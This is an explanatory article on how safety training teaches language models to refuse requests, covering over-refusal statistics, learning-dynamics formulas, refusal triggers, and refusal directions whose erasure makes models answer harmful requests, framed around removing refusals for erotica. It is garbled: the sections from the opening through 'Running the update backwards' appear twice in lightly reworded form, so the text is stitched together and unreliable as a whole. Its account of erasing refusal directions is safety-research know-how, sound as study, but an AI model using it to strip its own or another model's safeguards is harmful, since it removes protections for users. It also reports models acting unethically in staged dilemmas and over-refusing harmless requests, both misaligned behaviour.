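# Why safety-trained refusals are hard to remove selectively, and what happens when a model is tuned to produce explicit content

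## How safety training teaches a model to decline requests

Companies that offer large language models as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests. They usually set their policies by category of request, such as cybercrime, hate speech or explicit sexual content.

Developers sometimes want a finished model to answer one category of request that it used to decline, without changing anything else. The category is usually written erotica for adults. The difficulty is spillover, an unintended change in other refusals. Researchers disagree about its cause. All refusals may depend on one shared mechanism, or a careful developer may be able to adjust each category separately. Training on explicit material may change the character that the model plays, or the hard part may be distinguishing permitted sexual content from forbidden sexual content. All four explanations depend on how a model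 learns to refuse.

### From continuing text to declining

A chat assistant starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict what text comes next. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that such models reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately. Given the opening of a threatening letter, a base model will most likely continue it.

Developers change this by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The simplest examples for teaching refusal are pairs, each with a harmful request and a reply that declines it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

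L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a request, yᵢ the reply the developer wants, and p the probability the model gives to that reply. The refusal pairs go in with a much larger number of ordinary requests and helpful answers. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used 1,000 refusal pairs and 20,000 ordinary ones. They cite earlier work in which a share of about 5% was often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts. Refusing is cheap to teach, in other words, and a thousand examples have to stand in for every harmful request anyone might make.

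Preference training usually comes next. People, or another model, compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. In the standard version, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In comparisons used for safety training, the better reply is a refusal. For the model described in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), developers considered using refusals written by people but instead had the model produce its own under a special instruction. In production, developers repeat these stages and keep revising the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement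 Learning* (2026).

A third method trains the model against written rules. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category ("Erotic" is one, "Privacy" another), and every category has a specification that sets out which outputs are safe. The developers first give a reasoning model the prompt together with the specification, and record its reasoning and its answer. They throw out the unsafe answers, remove the specification from the prompt, and fine-tune on the rest, so that the model learns to apply the rules without having them in front of it. Reinforcement learning follows. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

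r = h × s

An answer that clearly breaks the policy receives no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but receives little reward, while one that includes an explanation and a workable alternative can receive much more.

OpenAI's older method rewarded the model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. That choice depended heavily on how a request was phrased. Yuan and colleagues show that an earlier model, o3, fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks but flatly refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same facts.

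Anthropic also trains its model, Claude, on written principles, which *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes as directly shaping Claude's behaviour. There is some evidence that training examples work better when they include reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude in staged dilemmas where it could reach a goal by unethical means. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined to do so reduced the rate of bad conduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave the ethical reasoning behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. These tests measured how a model acts when it works on its own, so they bear only indirectly on refusals in chat. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending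 on which set of written principles their earlier training had covered.

A model does not always follow the rules its developer writes for it. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI's earlier *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists reasons why its models still depart from the text. For example, a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave unexpectedly on requests unlike those it trained on.

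### Refusal rate and over-refusal

The basic measurement is the refusal rate, the share of a set of test requests that a model declines. Developers want it near 100% on harmful requests and near zero on harmless ones. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Test sets for over-refusal contain questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program written in the Python programming language.

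Researchers count refusals in different ways. Some search replies for phrases like "I'm sorry", while others have a second model read the whole reply, which also catches partial answers. Refusal rates from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares the main kinds of training on three base models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of harmful requests, many of them disguised, that drew a harmful reply. The second is the percentage of 250 harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the model declined.

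| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Example replies | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Example replies with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| Preferences | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

In all three models, plain imitation let through the most harm of the three methods and refused harmless questions most often. Preference training was the best at refusing harmful requests, though it used a different selection of prompts, which may account for part of its lead. Gemma trained with reasoning refused almost none of the harmless look-alikes. Over-refusal varies a great deal with the method, but in eight of the nine trained models it is higher than in the base model by at least several points, and in some by a wide margin.

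### Why a refusal spreads

Every training example changes parameters that the model also uses for other requests. Lu and colleagues describe the effect with a formula from the study of learning dynamics, which asks how training on one example changes a model's output on another. For a small training step on request x with reply y, the change on a different request x′ is approximately

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

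Here π is the model's probability for a reply, and η is the step size. G is the push that the training example gives the output, and A converts the result into a change in log-probability. K measures the similarity between the two requests. It is large when their outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way, so that a change made for one also changes the other. Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token (a word or part of a word) of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

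An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each training step teaches a model to refuse only the first of three prompts. We can measure its tendency to refuse in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of refusing to the chance of answering. Each step adds 1 to the log-odds for the first prompt and changes the log-odds for the other two in proportion to their similarity to the first.

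| Prompt | Similarity to the first | Chance of refusal before | After one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she is away? | 1.0 | 20% | 40% | 97% |
| How do I get into my own flat without my key? | 0.6 | 5% | 9% | 51% |
| How long should I boil an egg? | 0.1 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.6% |

The model now almost always refuses the burglar. Half the time, it also refuses the person who has lost a key, even though no training example included that person's prompt.

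Real models behave much like this. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on their mixture of refusal pairs and ordinary examples. The share of safe replies to harmful prompts passed 90% in the two larger models and reached 75% in the smallest, while refusals of harmless look-alikes rose above 20%. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing ordinary prompts, such as "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", climbed to about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. The similarity K between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high throughout training, though they estimated it from only 25 prompts of each kind.

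Similar internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes may cause over-refusal, or the two may only coincide. To test this, Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety training that pushed the representations apart, then ran the same safety training as before. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of look-alikes answered rose from 34% to 71% on a test set not used in the extra stage, while the safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. This is fairly good evidence that the similarity causes over-refusal.

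One might expect a simpler remedy to work, namely to include look-alikes in the training data with helpful answers attached. It does help, but Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain why some over-refusal survives it. They looked at gradients, the directions in which single examples push the parameters. Gradients from harmful prompts resemble one another, so they add up along a few directions. Those from look-alikes are more scattered. For a look-alike, write g for the gradient that would teach the correct helpful answer, g′ for the one that would teach a refusal, and ḡ for the combined gradient of the harmful prompts. A step on the harmful prompts then changes the look-alike's preference for refusing over answering by about

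η ⟨g′ − g, ḡ⟩

The brackets measure how closely two directions align. Chen and colleagues found that ḡ aligns more closely with g′ than with g, so the quantity is positive. Each training step on harmful prompts therefore makes the model more likely to refuse the look-alike, even though the look-alike is correctly labelled. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning with correctly labelled look-alikes raised the share of prompts answered on a hard test set from 26% to 66%. Removing the shared refusal component from the look-alikes' updates raised it to 72%.

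### Refusal triggers

The formula doesn't specify what makes two requests similar. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the answer. It defines a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training request after the wording that signals harm is removed. One example is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. The phrase "Can you help me" and the act of creating a video are both harmless, but because they appear in a request the model is trained to refuse, it learns to associate them with refusal, along with the fraud.

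To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and checked that GPT-4o would answer the cleaned version. They then gave the cleaned requests to a version of Llama 3 that initially refused few requests, both before and after safety training. It declined 3.6% of them before safety training, all of them after training on harmful requests alone, and still 71% when ordinary examples had most of the weight in training.

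They also rewrote the cleaned requests at three decreasing levels of similarity. Using new words for the same objects and actions barely changed the refusal rate, which was 70.6%. Dropping one element lowered it to 64.3%, and loosening the request until little of the original was left lowered it to 45.4%. The association here seems to depend more on a request's content than on its exact wording.

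The wording of refusals can matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divided typical refusals into a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Llama-3.1-8B trained on both parts answered 39% of one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Trained on the explanations alone, it answered 71%, and it still complied with only 2% to 6% of harmful requests. Part of the difference came from repetition, since the model answered only 44% of the harmless requests when every explanation in its training began with "Thank you for asking!"

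In a further experiment, Kim and Kim attached the stock sentence only to training requests containing a chosen word, such as "shoot". The model then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word. For "shoot", the share answered fell from 88% to 72%. Kim and Kim report that the share held steady for questions about the other words. This is mostly true, but for harmless questions about money it fell from 60% to 42% in every version where the stock sentence was attached to a different word. With 50 questions per word, that is a difference of nine questions, so it may be noise, but it is also consistent with refusals spreading from one subject to another.

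Refusals can spread far beyond harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues balanced their harmful training examples with about 22,000 general-purpose ones, the model refused 96% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. When they replaced the general-purpose examples with 248 harmless ones built from the triggers, it refused 1%. Refusals on the hardest look-alikes also fell, from nearly 100% to 59%, but the model had refused only 17% of those before safety training.

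### Running the update backwards

The learning-dynamics formula applies to answers as well as refusals, so a step that teaches the model to answer one request should also make it more likely to answer similar ones. Suppose that, after the first five steps in the three-prompt example, a developer wants the model to help people who have lost their keys. The developer trains it to answer the second prompt, using five more steps of the same size. The chance of refusing that prompt falls from 51% to below 1%. The question about the neighbour's flat moves six-tenths as far in log-odds, and its chance of refusal drops from 97% to 65%, although none of the new steps trained on it.

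This expectation needs testing, and it could fail for several reasons. The formula holds for small steps, but lifting refusals for a whole category takes many of them. The developer can also mix in retain data, which are examples of behaviour that should stay the same, to counter each downward push on the burglary question with an upward one. Most importantly, the result depends on the value 0.6, which I made up for illustration.

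## How safety training teaches a model to decline requests

Companies that offer large language models as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests. Developers usually set their policies by category of request, such as cybercrime, hate speech or explicit sexual content.

Developers sometimes want a finished model to answer one category of request that it used to decline, usually for written erotica for adults, while everything else stays the same. The difficulty is spillover, an unintended change in other refusals. Researchers disagree about its cause. Refusals of every kind may run through one shared mechanism, or a careful developer may be able to set each category separately. Training on explicit material may alter the character that the model plays. Or the hard part may be distinguishing permitted sexual content from forbidden sexual content. All four explanations depend on how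 a model learns to refuse.

### From continuing text to declining

A chat assistant starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text from the preceding text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that such models reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately. A base model given the opening of a threatening letter will most likely continue it.

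Developers change this by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The simplest examples for teaching refusal are pairs, each with a harmful request and a reply that declines it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a request, yᵢ the reply the developer wants, and p the probability the model gives to that reply. The refusal pairs go in with a much larger number of ordinary requests and helpful answers. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used 1,000 refusal pairs and 20,000 ordinary ones. They cite earlier work in which a share of about 5% was often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts. Refusing is cheap to teach, then, but a thousand examples have to stand in for every harmful request anyone might make.

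Preference training usually comes next. People, or another model, compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. In the standard version, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. For harmful requests, the better reply is a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes having the model produce its own refusals under a special instruction, after considering refusals written by people. In production, developers repeat these stages and keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

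A third method trains the model against written rules. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category ("Erotic" is one, "Privacy" another), and every category has a specification that sets out which outputs are safe. The developers first give a reasoning model the prompt together with the specification, and record its reasoning and its answer. They throw out the unsafe answers, remove the specification from the prompt, and fine-tune on the rest, so that the model learns to apply the rules without having them in front of it. Reinforcement learning follows. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

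r = h × s

An answer that clearly breaks the policy gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but gets little reward, while a refusal that gives a reason and offers a workable alternative can get much more.

OpenAI's older method rewarded the model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. That choice then depended heavily on how a request was phrased. Yuan and colleagues show an earlier model, o3, fully answering a technical question about setting off fireworks but refusing outright when asked for the same facts in more suspicious words.

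Anthropic also trains its model, Claude, on written principles, which *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes as directly shaping Claude's behaviour. There is some evidence that examples teach better when they include reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) put Claude in staged dilemmas where it could reach a goal by unethical means. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined to do so cut the rate of bad conduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasoning behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The dilemmas tested how a model acts when it works on its own, so the results bear only indirectly on refusals in chat. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending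 on which written principles their earlier training had covered.

Written rules do not guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI's earlier *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists reasons why its models still depart from it. One is that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave unexpectedly on requests unlike those it trained on.

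### Refusal rate and over-refusal

The basic measurement is the refusal rate, the share of test requests that a model declines. Developers want it near 100% on harmful requests and near zero on harmless ones. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it usually happens because the request resembles a harmful one. Test sets for over-refusal contain questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program written in the Python programming language.

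Researchers count refusals in different ways. Some search replies for phrases like "I'm sorry", while others use a second model to classify the whole reply, which also catches partial answers. Refusal rates from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared several kinds of training on three base models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of harmful requests, many of them disguised, that drew a harmful reply. The second is the percentage of 250 harmless look-alikes that the model declined.

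| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Example replies | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Example replies with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| Preferences | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Of the three methods, plain imitation let through the most harmful requests and refused harmless questions most often in all three models. Preference training blocked harmful requests best, though it used a different selection of prompts, which may account for part of its lead. Gemma trained with reasoning refused almost none of the harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Over-refusal clearly varies with the method, but in the other eight trained models it was at least six points higher than in the base model, and usually far more.

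### Why a refusal spreads

Every training example changes parameters that the model also uses for other requests. Lu and colleagues describe the effect with a formula from the study of learning dynamics, which asks how training on one example changes a model's output on another. For a small training step on request x with reply y, the change on a different request x′ is approximately

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

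Here π is the model's probability for a reply and η is the size of the step. G is the training example's push on the output, and A converts the result into a change in log-probability. K measures the similarity, and is large when the outputs on the two requests depend on the same parameters in the same way, so that changing one also changes the other. Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token (a word or part of a word) of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

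In an invented example, each training step teaches a model to refuse only the first of three prompts. The tendency to refuse is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of refusing to the chance of answering. One step adds 1 to the log-odds for the first prompt and changes the log-odds for the other two in proportion to their similarity to the first.

| Prompt | Similarity to the first | Chance of refusal before | After one step | After five steps |
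|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she is away? | 1.0 | 20% | 40% | 97% |
| How do I get into my own flat without my key? | 0.6 | 5% | 9% | 51% |
| How long should I boil an egg? | 0.1 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.6% |

The model now refuses the burglar almost every time. About half the time, it also refuses the person who has lost a key, although no training example mentioned a lost key.

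Real models behave much like this. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on their mixture of refusal pairs and ordinary examples. The share of safe replies to harmful prompts passed 90% in the two larger models and reached 75% in the smallest, while refusals of harmless look-alikes rose above 20%. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing ordinary prompts, such as a question about how hurricanes form, climbed to about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. The similarity K between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high throughout, though Lu and colleagues estimated it from only 25 prompts of each kind.

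Lu and colleagues also added a stage before safety training that pushed apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, then ran the same safety training as before. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of look-alikes answered rose from 34% to 71% on a test set not used in the extra stage. The safety score fell from 95% to 94%. This is fairly good evidence that high similarity causes over-refusal rather than just coinciding with it.

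One might expect a simpler remedy to work, namely to include look-alikes in the training data with helpful answers attached. It does help, but Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain why some over-refusal survives it. They looked at gradients, the directions in which single examples push the parameters. Gradients from harmful prompts resemble one another, so they add up along a few directions. Those from look-alikes are more scattered. For a look-alike, write g for the gradient that would teach the correct helpful answer, g′ for the one that would teach a refusal, and ḡ for the combined gradient of the harmful prompts. A step on the harmful prompts then changes the look-alike's preference for refusing over answering by about

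η ⟨g′ − g, ḡ⟩

The brackets measure how closely two directions agree. Chen and colleagues found that ḡ agrees more with g′ than with g, so the quantity is positive. Each training step on harmful prompts therefore pushes the model towards refusing the look-alike, even though the look-alike's own label is correct. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat with correctly labelled look-alikes raised the share of prompts it answered on a hard test set from 26% to 66%. Removing the shared refusal component from the look-alikes' updates raised the share to 72%.

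### Refusal triggers

The formula doesn't specify what makes two requests similar. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this by defining a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training request after the wording that signals harm is removed. The paper's example is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video with actors posing as real customers. Creating a video and the phrase "Can you help me" are both harmless, but they appear in a request the model is trained to refuse, so it learns to associate them with refusal along with the fraud.

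To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request while keeping the rest, and checked that GPT-4o would answer the cleaned version. They then gave the cleaned requests to a version of Llama 3 that initially refused little. It declined 3.6% of them before safety training and all of them after training on harmful requests alone. When ordinary examples carried most of the weight in training, it still declined 71%.

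They also rewrote the cleaned requests in three versions, each less similar to the original than the last. Using new words for the same objects and actions left the refusal rate almost unchanged, at 70.6%. Dropping one element lowered it to 64.3%, and loosening the request until little of the original was left lowered it to 45.4%. The association here seems to be with a request's content more than its exact wording.

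*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) showed that the wording of refusals in the training data can matter too. It split typical refusals into a stock apology saying the model cannot help and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Llama-3.1-8B trained on both parts answered 39% of one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When trained on the explanations alone, it answered 71% and still complied with only 2% to 6% of harmful requests. Repetition caused part of the difference, since adding "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation lowered the 71% to 44%.

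In a further experiment, Kim and Kim attached the stock sentence only to training requests containing a chosen word, such as "shoot". The model then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word. For "shoot", the share fell from 88% to 72%. They report that the rates for other words held steady, which is mostly true, but the share of harmless questions about money that the model answered dropped from 60% to 42% in every version where the stock sentence was attached to a different word. With 50 questions per word, that is a difference of nine questions, which may be noise but is also consistent with refusals spreading from one subject to another.

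Refusals can spread far beyond harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples balanced with about 22,000 general-purpose ones, it refused 96% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. When they replaced the general-purpose examples with 248 harmless ones built from the triggers, the model refused 1%. Its refusal rate on the hardest look-alikes also fell, from nearly 100% to 59%, but that rate had been only 17% before safety training.

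### Running the update backwards

The learning-dynamics formula applies to answers as well as refusals, so a step that teaches the model to answer one request should also make it more likely to answer similar ones. In the example with three prompts, suppose that after the first five steps the developer wants to help people who have lost their keys. Five more steps of the same size train the model to answer the question about one's own flat, and its chance of refusing that question falls from 51% to below 1%. The log-odds of refusing the question about the neighbour's flat fall six-tenths as far, which lowers the chance of refusal from 97% to 65%, although the developer didn't train the model to answer that question.

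This prediction needs testing, and it could fail for several reasons. The formula holds for small steps, but removing refusals for a whole category may take many. The developer can also mix in retain data, which are examples of behaviour that should stay the same, so that an upward push counters each downward push on the burglary question. The 0.6 is also an invented figure. Lu and colleagues measured similarity between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, which doesn't show how similar a request for an erotic story is to a request for malware in terms of the model's parameters.

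Experiments on over-refusal give mixed evidence. Xue and colleagues found that the harmless examples closest to the refusal triggers reduced needless refusals the most but also led to the most compliance with harmful requests. With these examples, the model complied with 8% of harmful requests in one test set, compared with about 4% when the harmless examples were looser paraphrases. This suggests that teaching a model to answer harmless look-alikes can also make it more likely to answer harmful requests. But Lu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues got their models to answer many more look-alikes with hardly any loss of safety. Both groups kept harmful examples in the training mixture and added methods for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

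### Declining and never having learned

A model may refuse to write something that it is able to write. If a model never learned how, changing its refusals won't teach it that skill. For example, a model pretrained on text with all erotica removed might agree to write a sex scene but write it badly, and its refusal rate would not show the problem.

Safety training of the kinds described here seems to act mainly on a model's willingness to produce harmful content, rather than its ability. Nguyen and colleagues also tried 2,000 adversarially worded harmful requests. The Llama base model produced harmful replies to 55.5% of them. After training on example replies, it still did so for 47.8%, so it could still produce the material when requests were phrased differently. Preference training lowered the figure to 21.8%, which shows that the model refused more often but not that it had lost the ability.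 They also traced which layers of each network influence refusal by copying internal activity from one run into another. In nearly all the trained models, the influence began at the first layer, which they took as a sign that concepts of harm come from pretraining.

Pretraining can also affect how well refusals survive later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two copies of a small model. In the last stretch of pretraining, one copy was trained on ordinary web pages and the other on safety material, and both then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. The copy trained on safety material lost less of its refusal behaviour during those later stages.

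Most large models were very probably trained on a good deal of erotica, so tuning them to write it mainly involves removing their refusals. The same applies to the categories they should still refuse. If the tuning also weakens refusals of cybercrime requests, that is dangerous only if the model can already write malware.

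## The view that all refusals share one mechanism

If training a model to answer one request makes it more likely to answer similar ones, spillover depends on which requests the model treats as similar. On one view, all the requests a model refuses are similar because they trigger the same internal mechanism. The model may recognise requests for malware and erotica by different signs, but both sets of signs activate the mechanism that produces refusals. A developer who weakens that mechanism so the model will write erotica would therefore also weaken its refusals of malware requests.

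This view has considerable support. Models decline very different requests in nearly the same words. They learn to refuse from one mixture of examples, where a general habit of refusing whatever seems harmful improves performance sooner than a dozen separate rules would. A single mechanism also fits how far refusals spread. Xue and colleagues' model refused grade-school arithmetic after training on harmful requests, which a rule about a particular category would hardly explain.

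### The refusal direction

At each step of processing, a language model's internal activity can be treated as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average vector for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones. The difference between the two gives a refusal direction, a pattern of activity that is stronger when the model is about to refuse.

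They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from a model's activity made the model answer harmful requests it had refused, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction changed scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 points in the largest model of each family, so the direction seemed largely separate from the models' abilities.

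The 100 harmful requests in the main test came from a collection with ten categories. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which surveys such collections, lists malware, fraud and sexual content among them. The main result pools all ten categories, and people usually mean this result when they say that a model has one refusal switch.

Arditi and colleagues were more careful. They called their result an existence proof and noted that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two later findings that complicate the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, so the direction is not unique. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that a model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. Neither finding rules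 out a refusal mechanism that all categories of request share.

### What a similarity of 0.5 means

If all refusals use one switch, directions computed from different categories should point the same way. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for two vectors u and v of length 1 is

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For example, if u = (1, 0) and v = (0.5, 0.87), their similarity is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Pushing the activity one unit along either vector therefore also moves it half a unit along the other.

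Erasing u affects v less than pushing along u does. If the activity is exactly v, erasing the part that lies along u leaves (0, 0.87). Its strength along v is 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.75, so the erasure has removed only a quarter. In general, the effect of a push on the other pattern is proportional to the similarity c, and the effect of an erasure is proportional to c². An erasure removes 81% of the other pattern at a similarity of 0.9, but only 16% at 0.4. We should therefore expect strengthening a direction to affect other refusals more than weakening it does.

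### Eleven sets of refusals

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared many kinds of refusal using 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Six sets concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice a model is not qualified to give. Two sets ask for things a chat model cannot do or treat it as a human being, two contain requests too vague or uncertain to answer, and one comes from a test of over-refusal. They computed a direction for each set and tested the directions on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

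The 11 directions in Gemma typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Sampling noise cannot explain why these values are below 1, since directions computed from different prompts in the same category had similarities of about 0.97 to 0.99. The similarities also vary in a pattern, which can be seen in a selection of five sets.

| | Crime | Inappropriate topics | Unqualified advice | Incomplete requests |
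|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Crime | | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Inappropriate topics | | | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Unqualified advice | | | | 0.47 |

The low similarity figures come mostly from comparing safety refusals with replies to unclear or impossible requests. The similarities are much higher among the refusals that a developer would worry about when removing one category of refusal.

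The middling values are also hard to interpret because, for ten of the 11 sets, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average for the same pool of harmless prompts. If two unrelated sets are as far from the harmless pool as from each other, the three averages form an equilateral triangle, and the lines from the harmless average to the other two meet at 60 degrees. The two sets would then have a similarity of 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees, without sharing any mechanism. Values of 0.8 and 0.9 are well above 0.5.

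Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided the problem by pairing each prompt the model should refuse with a similar harmless one. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts, each group on a common template. In one group, one prompt asks for the phone number of a person who does not exist, another asks for a real person's private number, and each has a near-copy that the model should answer. At the point in the network where the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most similar, their similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. That is a lot of overlap for refusals with such different grounds, though the figure is a maximum and the researchers kept only groups on which all six models behaved as intended.

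The overlap was also lopsided. Son and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect safety refusals, and it also detected refusals for lack of knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals for lack of knowledge detected safety refusals with 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then, in later processing, specifies the reason.

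### Strengthening and weakening the directions

Joad and colleagues next pushed each model along each direction and counted refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. With a strong push, nearly every direction made the models refuse nearly everything. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones.

Weaker pushes are a better test, because any push strong enough to make a model refuse everything gives the same result. At one intermediate strength, over-refusal in Gemma ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction, so some directions clearly have a stronger effect than others. But the trade-off between over-refusal and refusing harmful prompts is much the same. Four directions, from sets as different as crime and treating the model as human, each reached 65% or 66% over-refusal at some strength, and at that point the model refused 95% to 100%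 of harmful prompts. The exact levels are somewhat uncertain, because the weakest push gave over-refusal of 20% to 29% on a test set designed to start at 50%.

The direction affected how the models refused. When Gemma was pushed along the direction for requests that treat it as human, every refusal cited its limitations as a machine. Along the direction for incomplete requests, it mostly replied that it did not understand. Llama's refusals varied less and often cited safety whatever the direction.

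Weakening refusal is closer to what a developer does when lifting the restriction on a category of requests. Joad and colleagues erased a single direction derived from safety prompts, then tested the models on requests that Gemma had originally refused. The table gives the percentage of these requests that each model still refused.

| Requests | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |
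| Crime | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mixed safety concerns | 15 | 43 | 17 |
| Treating the model as human | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| Unsupported tasks | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| Indeterminate questions | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Incomplete requests | 34 | 11 | 15 |

Joad and colleagues summarise this as a broad collapse of safety refusals, with roughly 30% to 50% of non-safety refusals remaining. The summary fits Gemma best. Llama kept 43% of its refusals in one safety set but only 11% for incomplete requests. The Llama and Qwen results also lack a proper baseline, because the requests were chosen based on Gemma's refusals.

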